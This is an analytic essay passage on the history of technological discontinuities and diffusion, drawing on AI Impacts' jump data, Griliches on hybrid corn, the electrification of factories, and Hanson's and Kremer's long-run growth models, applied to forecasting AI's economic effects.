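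One objection is that such lists group different things under one name. Several people built early steamboats, but with different engines, hulls and ways of pushing the water, and some of the boats worked much better than others. The steamboat has many inventors if every boat driven by steam counts as the same invention, but each working design may have had only one. The lists also leave out everything that only one person invented, so we cannot use them alone to estimate how common simultaneous invention is.

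Ogburn and Thomas give us a reason to doubt that progress has to wait for a particular genius, but not a reason to think that progress is smooth, because an invention can be within many people's reach and still work on a new principle. Even the clearest cases of two people inventing the same thing show less than people sometimes claim. Maudslay made a famous screw-cutting lathe in the 1790s, a few years after a Frenchman named Senot designed a similar one. According to Mokyr, nobody ever built Senot's machine. The design was evidently within reach of more than one person, but only Maudslay had the surroundings to make it useful.

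### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for large steps more directly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, measures the size of a jump by how long the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the old record

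Suppose the old record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had averaged two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 units has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For trends that grow by a percentage, the same calculation works with logarithms. The scaled-up pump in the earlier example gained 49% in one year instead of the usual 2%, a jump of 19 years.

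AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record really departed from it.

Oddly, this measure gives a jump of zero if nothing happens for a century and an inventor then delivers a century's worth of progress at once. It also depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. The same 49% improvement in a pump would be a jump of nearly 200 years in an industry that improved by 0.2% a year, but only about ten weeks in one that improved by 40% a year. Large jumps are therefore much easier to find where progress had been slow.

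The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. In total the researchers counted 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, but they judged only 14 to be both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

| Event | What improved | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
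| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
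| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance | 140 |

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. This may be the closest anyone has come to answering this section's question with a number. The other 86% includes smaller jumps and large ones that the researchers thought uncertain, so it did not all come from small improvements.

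### What caused the jumps

About half of the ten events involved something that worked in a new way. The telegraph replaced ships for carrying messages, planes replaced ships for crossing the ocean, and missiles replaced planes for delivering weapons. Nuclear weapons released energy from atomic nuclei instead of chemical bonds, and the new superconductor was a ceramic, while earlier ones were mostly metals and alloys.

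The *Great Eastern*, by contrast, was mainly a much bigger ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds, and its owners sold it after years of losses. It then laid the second telegraph cable. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, was not very useful as a weapon. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier, but that nobody wanted to give up so much accuracy and explosive power for range.

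The first non-stop transatlantic flight is a clear case of a threshold effect. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners a few years later. If it could have flown the 1,600 miles across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Because planes lacked the range, they kept getting faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range reached 1,600 miles in 1919, the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed at once, rising to about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks people could have predicted the similar jump from missiles by watching rockets improve faster than planes.

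Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not suddenly reduce deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are too poor to be sure. The printing press made book production grow faster, cutting its doubling time from 104 years to 43, but the researchers found no robust jump.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden large advance is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old rate.

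### How far the choice of cases matters

The study cannot be used to estimate how often technologies jump in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media and offering a reward, and partly by searching online for graphs with abrupt rises (AI Impacts, 2019). They found robust large jumps in 32% of the trends, which they treat as a loose upper limit for technology as a whole. The completed cases do not include the duty of steam engines, so they do not show whether the best-known example had a jump.

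The number of jumps also depended heavily on which property the researchers measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked product features that may be good to have but are not the main point, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and they had two substantial jumps between them and no large ones. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. This supports the rule of measuring what buyers cared about and suggests that progress on such measures is fairly smooth, though six trends are a small sample.

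How far ahead of its time the *Great Eastern* was also depends on which curve we extend. British warships had been increasing in size faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. If we extend that curve instead of a straight or exponential one, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of its time, not 400. It then looks almost unremarkable, but only because the curve predicted ships of impossible size. Apparently, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

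Nuño Sempere tried to get a less biased sample by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had included a jump. He thought that 19 had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample) and guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. From this he estimated that roughly one technology in ten has a large, robust jump at some point, and that the chance in any given year is about 0.1%.

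Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but his measurements are worse. He admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. AI Impacts had also studied eight of his fifty technologies. He had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three. He also rejected AI Impacts' doubts about the fall in book prices after the printing press, which he considered an obvious jump hidden by poor data. Large jumps seem to be uncommon but not extremely rare, and nobody has a precise figure.

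### How Google DeepMind uses the base rate

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computation, data and research effort. This assumption rests partly on the base rate of large jumps, meaning how often they have happened in other technologies. If it is correct, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of systems before a much more capable one arrives.

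The argument starts from the enormous effort going into AI. When thousands of people work on improving one thing, they divide it into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one will not help much, because the others still limit progress. If the solutions can substitute for one another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, so it varies less than each gain does. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first, which leaves fewer large ones to find. The same should be true of any technology that people work hard to improve, so the paper examines AI Impacts' historical cases and concludes that large jumps are rare.

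The history does not really test the step about effort. Grace lists it as an open question whether trends jump less often when people work harder on them. There is some evidence that they do, because the measures closest to a product's purpose have improved more smoothly, but large industries were not trying to maximise several of the trends with big jumps, such as the altitude of man-made objects. After the study, Grace also thought that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

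Measuring jumps in years of progress can also understate their importance in a fast-moving field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a new method that cut the requirement a thousandfold overnight would be a jump of less than seven years. AI Impacts would not count that as substantial, though anyone responsible for safety would surely want to know about it. The rarity of hundred-year jumps in slower technologies is therefore only weak evidence that AI will not have dangerous jumps.

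The paper allows that a shift to a completely different approach could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, and the researchers say they would then have to rethink their whole plan. They find threshold effects the most convincing reason to expect jumps, but they expect these effects to matter little, because other fields have thresholds too, and jumps are still rare there. That is a fair point about the average technology, but it is less reassuring for technologies that resemble the planes of 1919, where steady progress on one measure had no visible effect until another measure passed a critical value.

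The paper's assumption is also compatible with sudden change in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow very quickly, and capabilities could rise sharply from one month to the next while still rising smoothly with effort. The researchers say this explicitly and consider such acceleration plausible. Their argument, even if entirely correct, is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. It counts only against a sudden leap in capabilities from the same amount of research effort.

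## How long inventions take to spread, and what that implies for AI

Even if AI capabilities rise smoothly, as Google DeepMind's researchers expect, we can't infer from that how soon they will change the economy. Steam power took most of a century to do so. The gradual-growth argument relies on diffusion, so we need to know what slows diffusion and whether the same causes apply to AI.

### Hybrid corn

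Much of the research on diffusion goes back to a study of American corn. Breeders make hybrid corn by inbreeding separate lines of the plant for several generations and then crossing them. George Shull suggested the idea in 1908, but the seed was far too expensive to sell until 1918, when Donald Jones found a cheaper way to cross the lines. Iowa's farmers planted hybrids on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90% in 1940. Alabama's farmers did not plant much hybrid corn until about 1948.

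To find out why, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped logistic curves to the figures for 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Each curve gave the year in which hybrids reached 10% of their final level, how fast they spread, and the final level itself. At a speed of 1, hybrids took four years to go from 12% to 88% of their final level, and at a speed of 0.5 they took eight. Iowa's speed was 1.02 and Alabama's was 0.51.

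When hybrid corn reached a region depended mainly on seed companies. A hybrid that does well in Iowa may fail in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases are different, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Seed companies went first where they expected to make the most money, which explains why the business took off in the Midwest although the key invention came from Connecticut. Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports a rank correlation of 0.7 between the density of corn growing in a district and how early hybrids arrived there, or 0.9 without the Southeast.

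Once farmers could buy suitable seed, how fast hybrid corn spread depended largely on how much they stood to gain. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. A 20% gain is ten bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only four on land that yields 20. Across the states, the yield before hybrids and the average corn acreage per farm together account for about two-thirds of the variation in speed. Griliches thought a larger gain gives people a stronger reason to switch and takes less time to notice. Farmers did not simply trust the seed companies, and almost none planted only hybrids the first time.

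Griliches admits that he could not fully separate the effect of profit from that of poverty, because regions with poor corn also tended to have poor farmers, who might have been slower to switch for other reasons. His result on starting dates is important either way, because it shows that for most of Alabama's delay, nobody had bred a hybrid worth planting there. The share of land planted with hybrids alone could make the state's farmers look more stubborn than they were.

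### How long technologies take to reach a country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. It reports that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Nobody recorded the date on which each country adopted each technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of later growth. In their model, use of a technology rises steeply just after it arrives and then flattens out, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. In their earlier draft, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), the curves for steam and motor merchant ships imply adoption in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise dates for only about 65% of country-technology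 pairs.

The delays have become much shorter. In the draft, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and this trend was already under way long before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average delay of 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in years |
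|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar cells | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Part of this trend may be an artifact of the data. Figures that end in 2023 cannot include a fifty-year delay for a technology invented in 2009, because any country that takes that long has not adopted it yet. The 4G figure also counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. Still, the delays for computers and the internet are so much shorter than those for telephones and electricity that the trend is probably real.

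Solar cells and electric cars do not fit the pattern of newer inventions spreading faster. Both are fairly recent, but they were too expensive for most uses for decades. The delay is measured from the date of invention, so it includes the time engineers took to make the product good enough to buy. For AI, the delay depends heavily on which starting date we choose. AI has spread about as slowly as solar power if we count from the first neural networks in the 1950s, but it looks more like the internet if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

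A technology can also reach a country soon after its invention without being used much there. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them.

### Why electric motors needed new factories

An invention can be available for decades before it is widely used, as electricity was. Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. But in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. The economic historian Paul David told his colleagues about this in 1990 to persuade them that computers might follow a similar path, according to History News Network.

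A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts that drove all the machines through belts. Machines had to stand near the shafts, so owners stacked them on several floors around the engine. The engine and the shafts had to run even when only one machine was in use. Some owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, these owners were often disappointed with the savings, and many others kept choosing steam until about 1910.

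The larger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required and switch on only the ones they needed. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy this saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same workers and equipment. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect the new factories to a marked speedup in American manufacturing productivity growth after the First World War.

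An owner with a working steam-powered factory had good reason to delay switching to electricity. The old building and shafts were already paid for, while the new layout required a new building, and nobody yet knew the best way to design one. For many owners, electricity wasn't very useful until someone had invented a different kind of factory, so the delay was not just a failure to see its value.

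### Why improvements can come too slowly

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed a general theory of this problem in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). They divide the economy into firms that improve the core technology, such as computer chips, and firms that find applications for it. Improvements by either group raise the value of improvements by the other, so better chips make it more worthwhile to design new products, which in turn make it more worthwhile to design better chips.

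Suppose a chipmaker can spend £6 million on a faster chip, and a maker of hearing aids can spend £6 million on a design that uses it. Either improvement alone is worth £4 million, but the two together are worth £20 million, and the firms split whatever they gain equally. If both invest, each receives £10 million and makes a £4 million profit. If only one invests, it receives £2 million and loses £4 million. The firms would be better off if both invested, but each may sensibly wait until it is sure the other will invest.

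Even firms that trust each other will tend to invest too little, because each pays the whole cost of its own improvement and receives only part of the benefit. Firms that use the same technology also help each other without being paid for it. When hearing-aid makers buy more chips, the chipmaker has more reason to improve them, and this helps firms that make radios or cars. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that an economy of separate firms will get "too little, too late" from its general-purpose technologies.

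On this theory, breakthroughs and diffusion partly depend on each other, because the core technology improves more slowly when people have found few uses for it, and people find fewer uses when it improves slowly. A single large buyer can speed up both by promising to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, as the American military did for early computer chips.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

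How long an invention takes to spread is a separate question from how long it keeps raising growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three inventions to explain the difference.

The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, so it raised productivity while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had light bulbs, the gain was complete. Suppose productivity would otherwise grow by 2% a year, and light bulbs raise it by a total of 5% over twenty years. Growth rises to about 2.25% a year for those twenty years, then goes back to 2%. The economy stays 5% richer than it would have been without light bulbs.

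The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, is an example of a general-purpose technology. It led to other inventions, including motor-driven factories. Each of these, much like the light bulb, gives growth a temporary boost. If a new one arrives before the last has finished spreading, the boosts overlap and growth stays high for much longer. The core technology also keeps getting cheaper, so people can use it where it was once too expensive. Growth returns to normal only when people run out of new uses for it.

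The microscope improved research itself. Suppose it permanently lets scientists make 10% more discoveries each year. Every laboratory may have a microscope within twenty years, but the extra discoveries keep coming after that, and each adds its own gain. A one-time improvement in research can therefore raise the growth rate, whereas a one-time improvement in lighting raises only the level of output. But if discoveries become so much harder to make that the 10% gain disappears, the boost from the microscope also fades, though more slowly than the boost from lighting.

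Baily and colleagues think that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, probably belongs with both the dynamo and the microscope. They find the strongest evidence that the core technology keeps improving, and the weakest that firms have widely adopted it. Their evidence on research is fairly indirect. Scientists' share of requests to Anthropic's Claude was about seven times their share of jobs, but tasks of scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all requests. An early version of the paper cited a study which reported that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials, but Baily and colleagues removed the citation after the study author's institution questioned whether the work was genuine.

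Hybrid corn was also a method of inventing, and Baily and colleagues list it as a forerunner. It still took more than fifteen years to get from Iowa's first seed companies to farmers in Georgia, because someone had to use the method separately in each place. So even when an invention improves research, the results may not reach everyone quickly.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, use this history to argue against the idea of a sudden transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that its effects will probably arrive over decades. Their argument goes roughly like this:

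1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory builds a more capable model.
2. Between a new capability and widespread use, developers have to turn the capability into products, and people and organisations have to adopt those products.
3. Developers often need experience from real use to make a product reliable, and they cannot get this experience all at once.
4. Where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt AI only as fast as they can establish that it is safe.
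5. Organisations need time to change their jobs, rules and habits, as factory owners did with electricity.
6. Better models do not remove these limits.
7. So the economic effects of AI will be gradual, even if its capabilities improve quickly.

Self-driving cars are their main example for the third premise. A car that drives well only most of the time is not ready to sell, so developers spent many years on test drives to find and fix the rare failures. For the fourth premise, they use a tool meant to warn American hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in real hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. After an experience like that, it is reasonable for a hospital to take its time adopting the next tool.

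The first two premises are hard to deny, and most of the disagreement is about the sixth. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system might help to redesign the organisation that adopts it. The organisation might also need less redesign. If a system can read the same emails and use the same software as an office worker, a firm could give it a job without changing much else. But the firm would still have to find out whether the system does the job properly and who is responsible when it doesn't. These questions may take longer to settle than the technical ones, especially in medicine and law.

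### What the adoption figures show

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. American firms have been slower. According to Baily and colleagues, only about 9% told the US Census Bureau in mid-2025 that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The bureau has since asked about a wider range of uses, which gives higher figures. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months while the question stayed the same.

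If every firm eventually uses AI, a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months is a speed of about 0.38 on the scale Griliches used for hybrid corn. Hybrids spread at that speed in Florida, one of the slowest states. At that rate, AI use among firms would take between ten and eleven years to rise from 12% to 88%. The speed for ChatGPT users is about 1.1, slightly faster than hybrids in Iowa. The figure for firms is rough because it depends on one short period and on rounded percentages.

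Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between stages helps explain the gap. A person can try ChatGPT free in a few minutes, which is much easier than changing how a company works. The two figures also count different things. Most American firms are very small, and the Census figure counts each firm once, whatever its size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI in mid-2025 was 14.9%. Managers also may not know that their staff use AI. A survey that Baily and colleagues cite found that about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, far more than the Census figure for firms would lead us to expect.

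None of these figures measures how much people use AI. A firm counts as a user if one employee drafts advertisements with it, just as an Iowa farmer could try hybrids on a small corner of a field. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the survey that found 40% of adults using generative AI also found that the technology assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that saw any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

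We would expect roughly this from the history of electric motors, but we would also see it if AI were simply less useful than its makers claim. The figures are evidence against very slow versions of the argument. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5% to half of American factory power, a speed of about 0.15. Firms are taking up AI more than twice as fast, though this compares the share of firms that use AI at all with the share of power that came from motors.

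### Inside the AI laboratories

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an intelligence explosion requires AI systems that speed up AI research, not adoption by hospitals, law firms or small businesses. Only a handful of laboratories do most of that research. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a company that uses its best models for its own research before the public can use them.

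Most of the causes of delay in this section are weaker in AI laboratories. Griliches found that new seed went first to the places with the most to gain, and that farmers switched faster when the gain was large. An AI laboratory could gain a great deal from faster research. Its staff already understand the technology, and most of their work is writing code and running experiments on computers. According to Baily and colleagues, early users of AI before ChatGPT were concentrated in firms that had been digital from the start, because these firms had less to reorganise.

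The problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe also mostly disappears. The laboratory both makes the core technology and is one of its first users, so it gains from both and doesn't have to wait for another company to act. Its researchers can also use a model before it is a finished product. A tool that fails one time in ten is useless for driving a car, but may be very useful to a programmer who can test its output and discard the failures. The laboratories already report that their models write much of their code.

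Some limits remain even there. An experiment may take weeks to run however quickly someone designs it, and a laboratory needs enough computers to run ten times as many. Researchers also have to check results they did not produce themselves, and mistakes in AI research aren't always as easy to spot as a program that crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth premise may apply too, if a laboratory decides its own systems are too dangerous to use freely. These limits could slow a feedback loop considerably, but they differ from the ones that delayed electric motors, so the twenty or forty years that electricity took are poor evidence of how long these limits will last.

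The reply therefore counters the argument that slow diffusion rules out an intelligence explosion, but it leaves intact most of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about the wider economy. A laboratory could have systems far better than any human researcher while most hospitals were still deciding whether to trust last year's version. It is much less clear whether that situation could last. Systems that capable might find ways to make themselves easier to adopt, and new companies built around them could take customers from firms slow to change, as happened to the owners of old steam-powered factories.

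## Whether past changes in the growth rate had a key invention behind them

Delays of twenty or forty years barely show when we look at the world economy over thousands of years. On that scale, the growth rate has changed perhaps only two or three times, each time by an enormous factor. If a new invention caused each change, the key-invention argument doesn't have to rest on steam alone. But growth may instead have sped up because larger populations have more ideas, in which case the speedup need not have depended on any single invention.

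### Three growth modes and a possible fourth

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of eras, each with a roughly constant doubling time for the economy. Elsewhere he calls such an era a growth mode.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
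| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

The figure for hunting comes from population. The number of humans grew from perhaps 10,000 two million years ago to 4 million when farming began, which is between eight and nine doublings.

Hanson then supposes that there is another change like the last two. Growth would speed up 60 to 250 times, and he concludes that the world economy would double in a week to a month. The 15-year doubling time in the table doesn't quite fit this conclusion, since dividing it by 60 gives three months and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. A figure from Hanson's earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), fits better. He estimates there that the change to industry is still unfinished, and that the industrial mode by itself doubles output every 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks. Dividing that by 250 gives 1.3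 weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives 5.5.

An economy that doubles every two weeks becomes about 67 million times larger in a year. Hanson doesn't expect growth to jump to that rate all at once. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

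The forecast depends heavily on how we count the modes. Hanson also fitted a model that adds the modes together, and it needed an extra one between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. With this extra mode, the past speed-ups range from about 4 times to about 270 times, and the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. Hanson prefers the model with three modes. But when he fitted both models to data that stopped in 1900, his preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century, while the one with the extra mode predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

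### Ordinary inventions and very rare ones

Hanson thinks most inventions do not affect the growth rate. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually improves the tractor only slightly. The world economy has far more parts, so he expects it to improve even more smoothly. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no technology visibly changed its growth rate, even though computers spread through most offices in those years.

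Yet he also thinks a few very rare innovations "suddenly change everything". One led to farming and another to industry, and he considers both far more powerful than fire, writing, computers or plastics.

Hanson infers these innovations from the changes in growth, however, and does not say what they were, though for industry he tentatively suggests a network of specialists who spread knowledge faster than the older exchange of seeds and tools. His evidence, which he considers weak, is that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. If he is right, the industrial era did have a key innovation, but it was more a way of spreading knowledge, as when pump makers shared their drawings, than a machine like the steam engine.

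A new mode can also begin long before anyone notices it. Suppose an old sector makes 99% of output and grows by 1% a year, while a new sector makes the other 1% and grows by 10%. The whole economy grows by 1.1% in the first year, by 1.7% after 25 years and by 4.8% after fifty, when the new sector makes about two-fifths of output. The faster growth in year fifty comes from whatever started the new sector half a century earlier. Hanson's modes are therefore compatible with a key invention that has little effect on total growth for a long time. Steam contributed too little before 1830 to have caused the first speedup in British growth, although it is usually described as an invention of this kind.

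Hanson also considers why earlier economies did not grow faster, if faster growth was possible. One explanation is that a new growth mode cannot start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. An invention might then start the new mode, but the timing would depend on growth in the old one.

### Water rising towards a plateau

For the next change in the growth rate, Hanson looks for something that would affect nearly every part of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly reduce the cost of capital in manufacturing, which makes up less than 10% of American output. Machines that replace human labour are a better candidate, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

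But machines have replaced workers for centuries without setting off explosive growth. To explain why this might change, Hanson imagines a landscape where each place is a task, and the height of the ground shows how much better people are at it than machines. Gourmet cooking, for example, is on high ground. Water covers the tasks that machines already do best, and it rises as machines become cheaper or more capable.

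When machines become able to do a task, they replace the people who did it, but they also make some of the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of stable hands and raised the pay of the people who designed cars. Hanson thinks the gains to other workers have so far outweighed the losses.

Now suppose the water rises by a metre a year and floods ten tasks each time, until it reaches a wide plateau with 500 tasks at almost the same height. Machines take over ten tasks a year for decades and then 500 in one year, although they improved no faster that year than before. This is a threshold effect like the one in Hanson's model of falling machine prices. The economy would then grow much faster for three reasons:

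- People can build a machine worker in much less time than they need to raise and train a human one.
- The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so the cost of workers would fall just as fast.
- Computers would improve more quickly as more people used and developed them.

The plateau, a large group of tasks that machines would take over at about the same time, may not exist. Hanson expects one if the cheapest capable machines are brain emulations, or computer simulations of scanned human brains, because these would have roughly our strengths and weaknesses. Machines that were far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others would take over gradually. Even after machines take over a plateau, the few tasks still left to people could hold back growth if everything else depends on them.

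As with steam, this supports the gradual-growth argument only once the right kind of machine exists. A brain emulation would be a new kind of machine, though Hanson likes the idea partly because engineers could copy a brain without understanding how the mind works.

### When returns on investment rise far enough

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, reaches a threshold by a different route. Some of the world's capital makes goods for people to consume, and the rest makes more capital. Call the share that makes more capital s, and the yearly return on it A. Under a standard assumption about how people weigh risk, investors will supply the share s only if

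A = (p − n) / (i − s)

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, and n is population growth, which was 1.4% when Hanson wrote. Investors keep a share i of the return, and the rest goes to others, such as competitors who copy a new product. Hanson sets i at 50%, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

The economy grows at a rate of s × A, where A is the return on investment. Hanson estimates that s was 34% in 1995, which gives a return of 10% and growth of 3.4% a year. If s were 45%, the return would be 32% and growth about 14%. At 49%, the return would be 160% and growth 78%. While s is low, better technology mainly leads people to invest more. As s approaches its limit, i, people have little room to invest more, so better technology raises returns and growth instead, and the economy switches to a fast mode.

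A single technology would be unlikely to cause this switch, because it would have to raise the return on the worst project that anybody still thinks worth doing. Even nearly free electricity would not be enough, since consumers pay mostly for delivery. Hanson thought that no technology so far had met this condition, which rules out steam. But all new technologies together might meet it, and he extrapolated the rise in investment since 1750 to estimate a date near 2150 for the switch.

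This version of the threshold fits the gradual-growth argument well, but the date is very rough because the estimate for 1750 uses data from only two countries. If investors keep the whole return, or profit at other people's expense, the model has no fast mode. In 2008 Hanson was more willing to think that one invention could be broad enough, provided it replaced human labour in general.

### More people and more ideas

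Other economists see one continuous acceleration in the long record instead of separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains it with a feedback loop in which new ideas let the land feed more people, and more people have more ideas. A growing population has to divide its land among more people, but everyone can use the same ideas.

With a fixed amount of land, output is

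Y = A × P^α

where A is the level of technology, P is population, and α is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Kremer then makes two assumptions:

1. Population rises until output per person falls back to a fixed level, as Thomas Malthus argued. Population therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.
2. Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, however many people there are. Technology therefore grows at the rate g × P, where g measures how productive each person is at research.

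Together they give

growth rate of population = g × P / (1 − α)

Using estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer found that population grew by about 0.52% a year for each billion people alive. Under this rule, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. The table compares the rule with his data, which give the average growth from each date to the next on his list.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth by the rule (% a year) | Estimated growth (% a year) |
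|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

By this rule, 500 million people become a billion in 191 years, two billion in another 95 and four billion in another 48. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 382 years. Growth accelerates only because more people are having ideas, while g stays constant and no invention is special.

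The same loop can explain why the Industrial Revolution looks sudden. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up with it and people stay poor. Eventually technology improves faster than population can grow, and income per person starts to rise. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) also studies a model in which living standards barely change for thousands of years and then rise sharply in less than two centuries.

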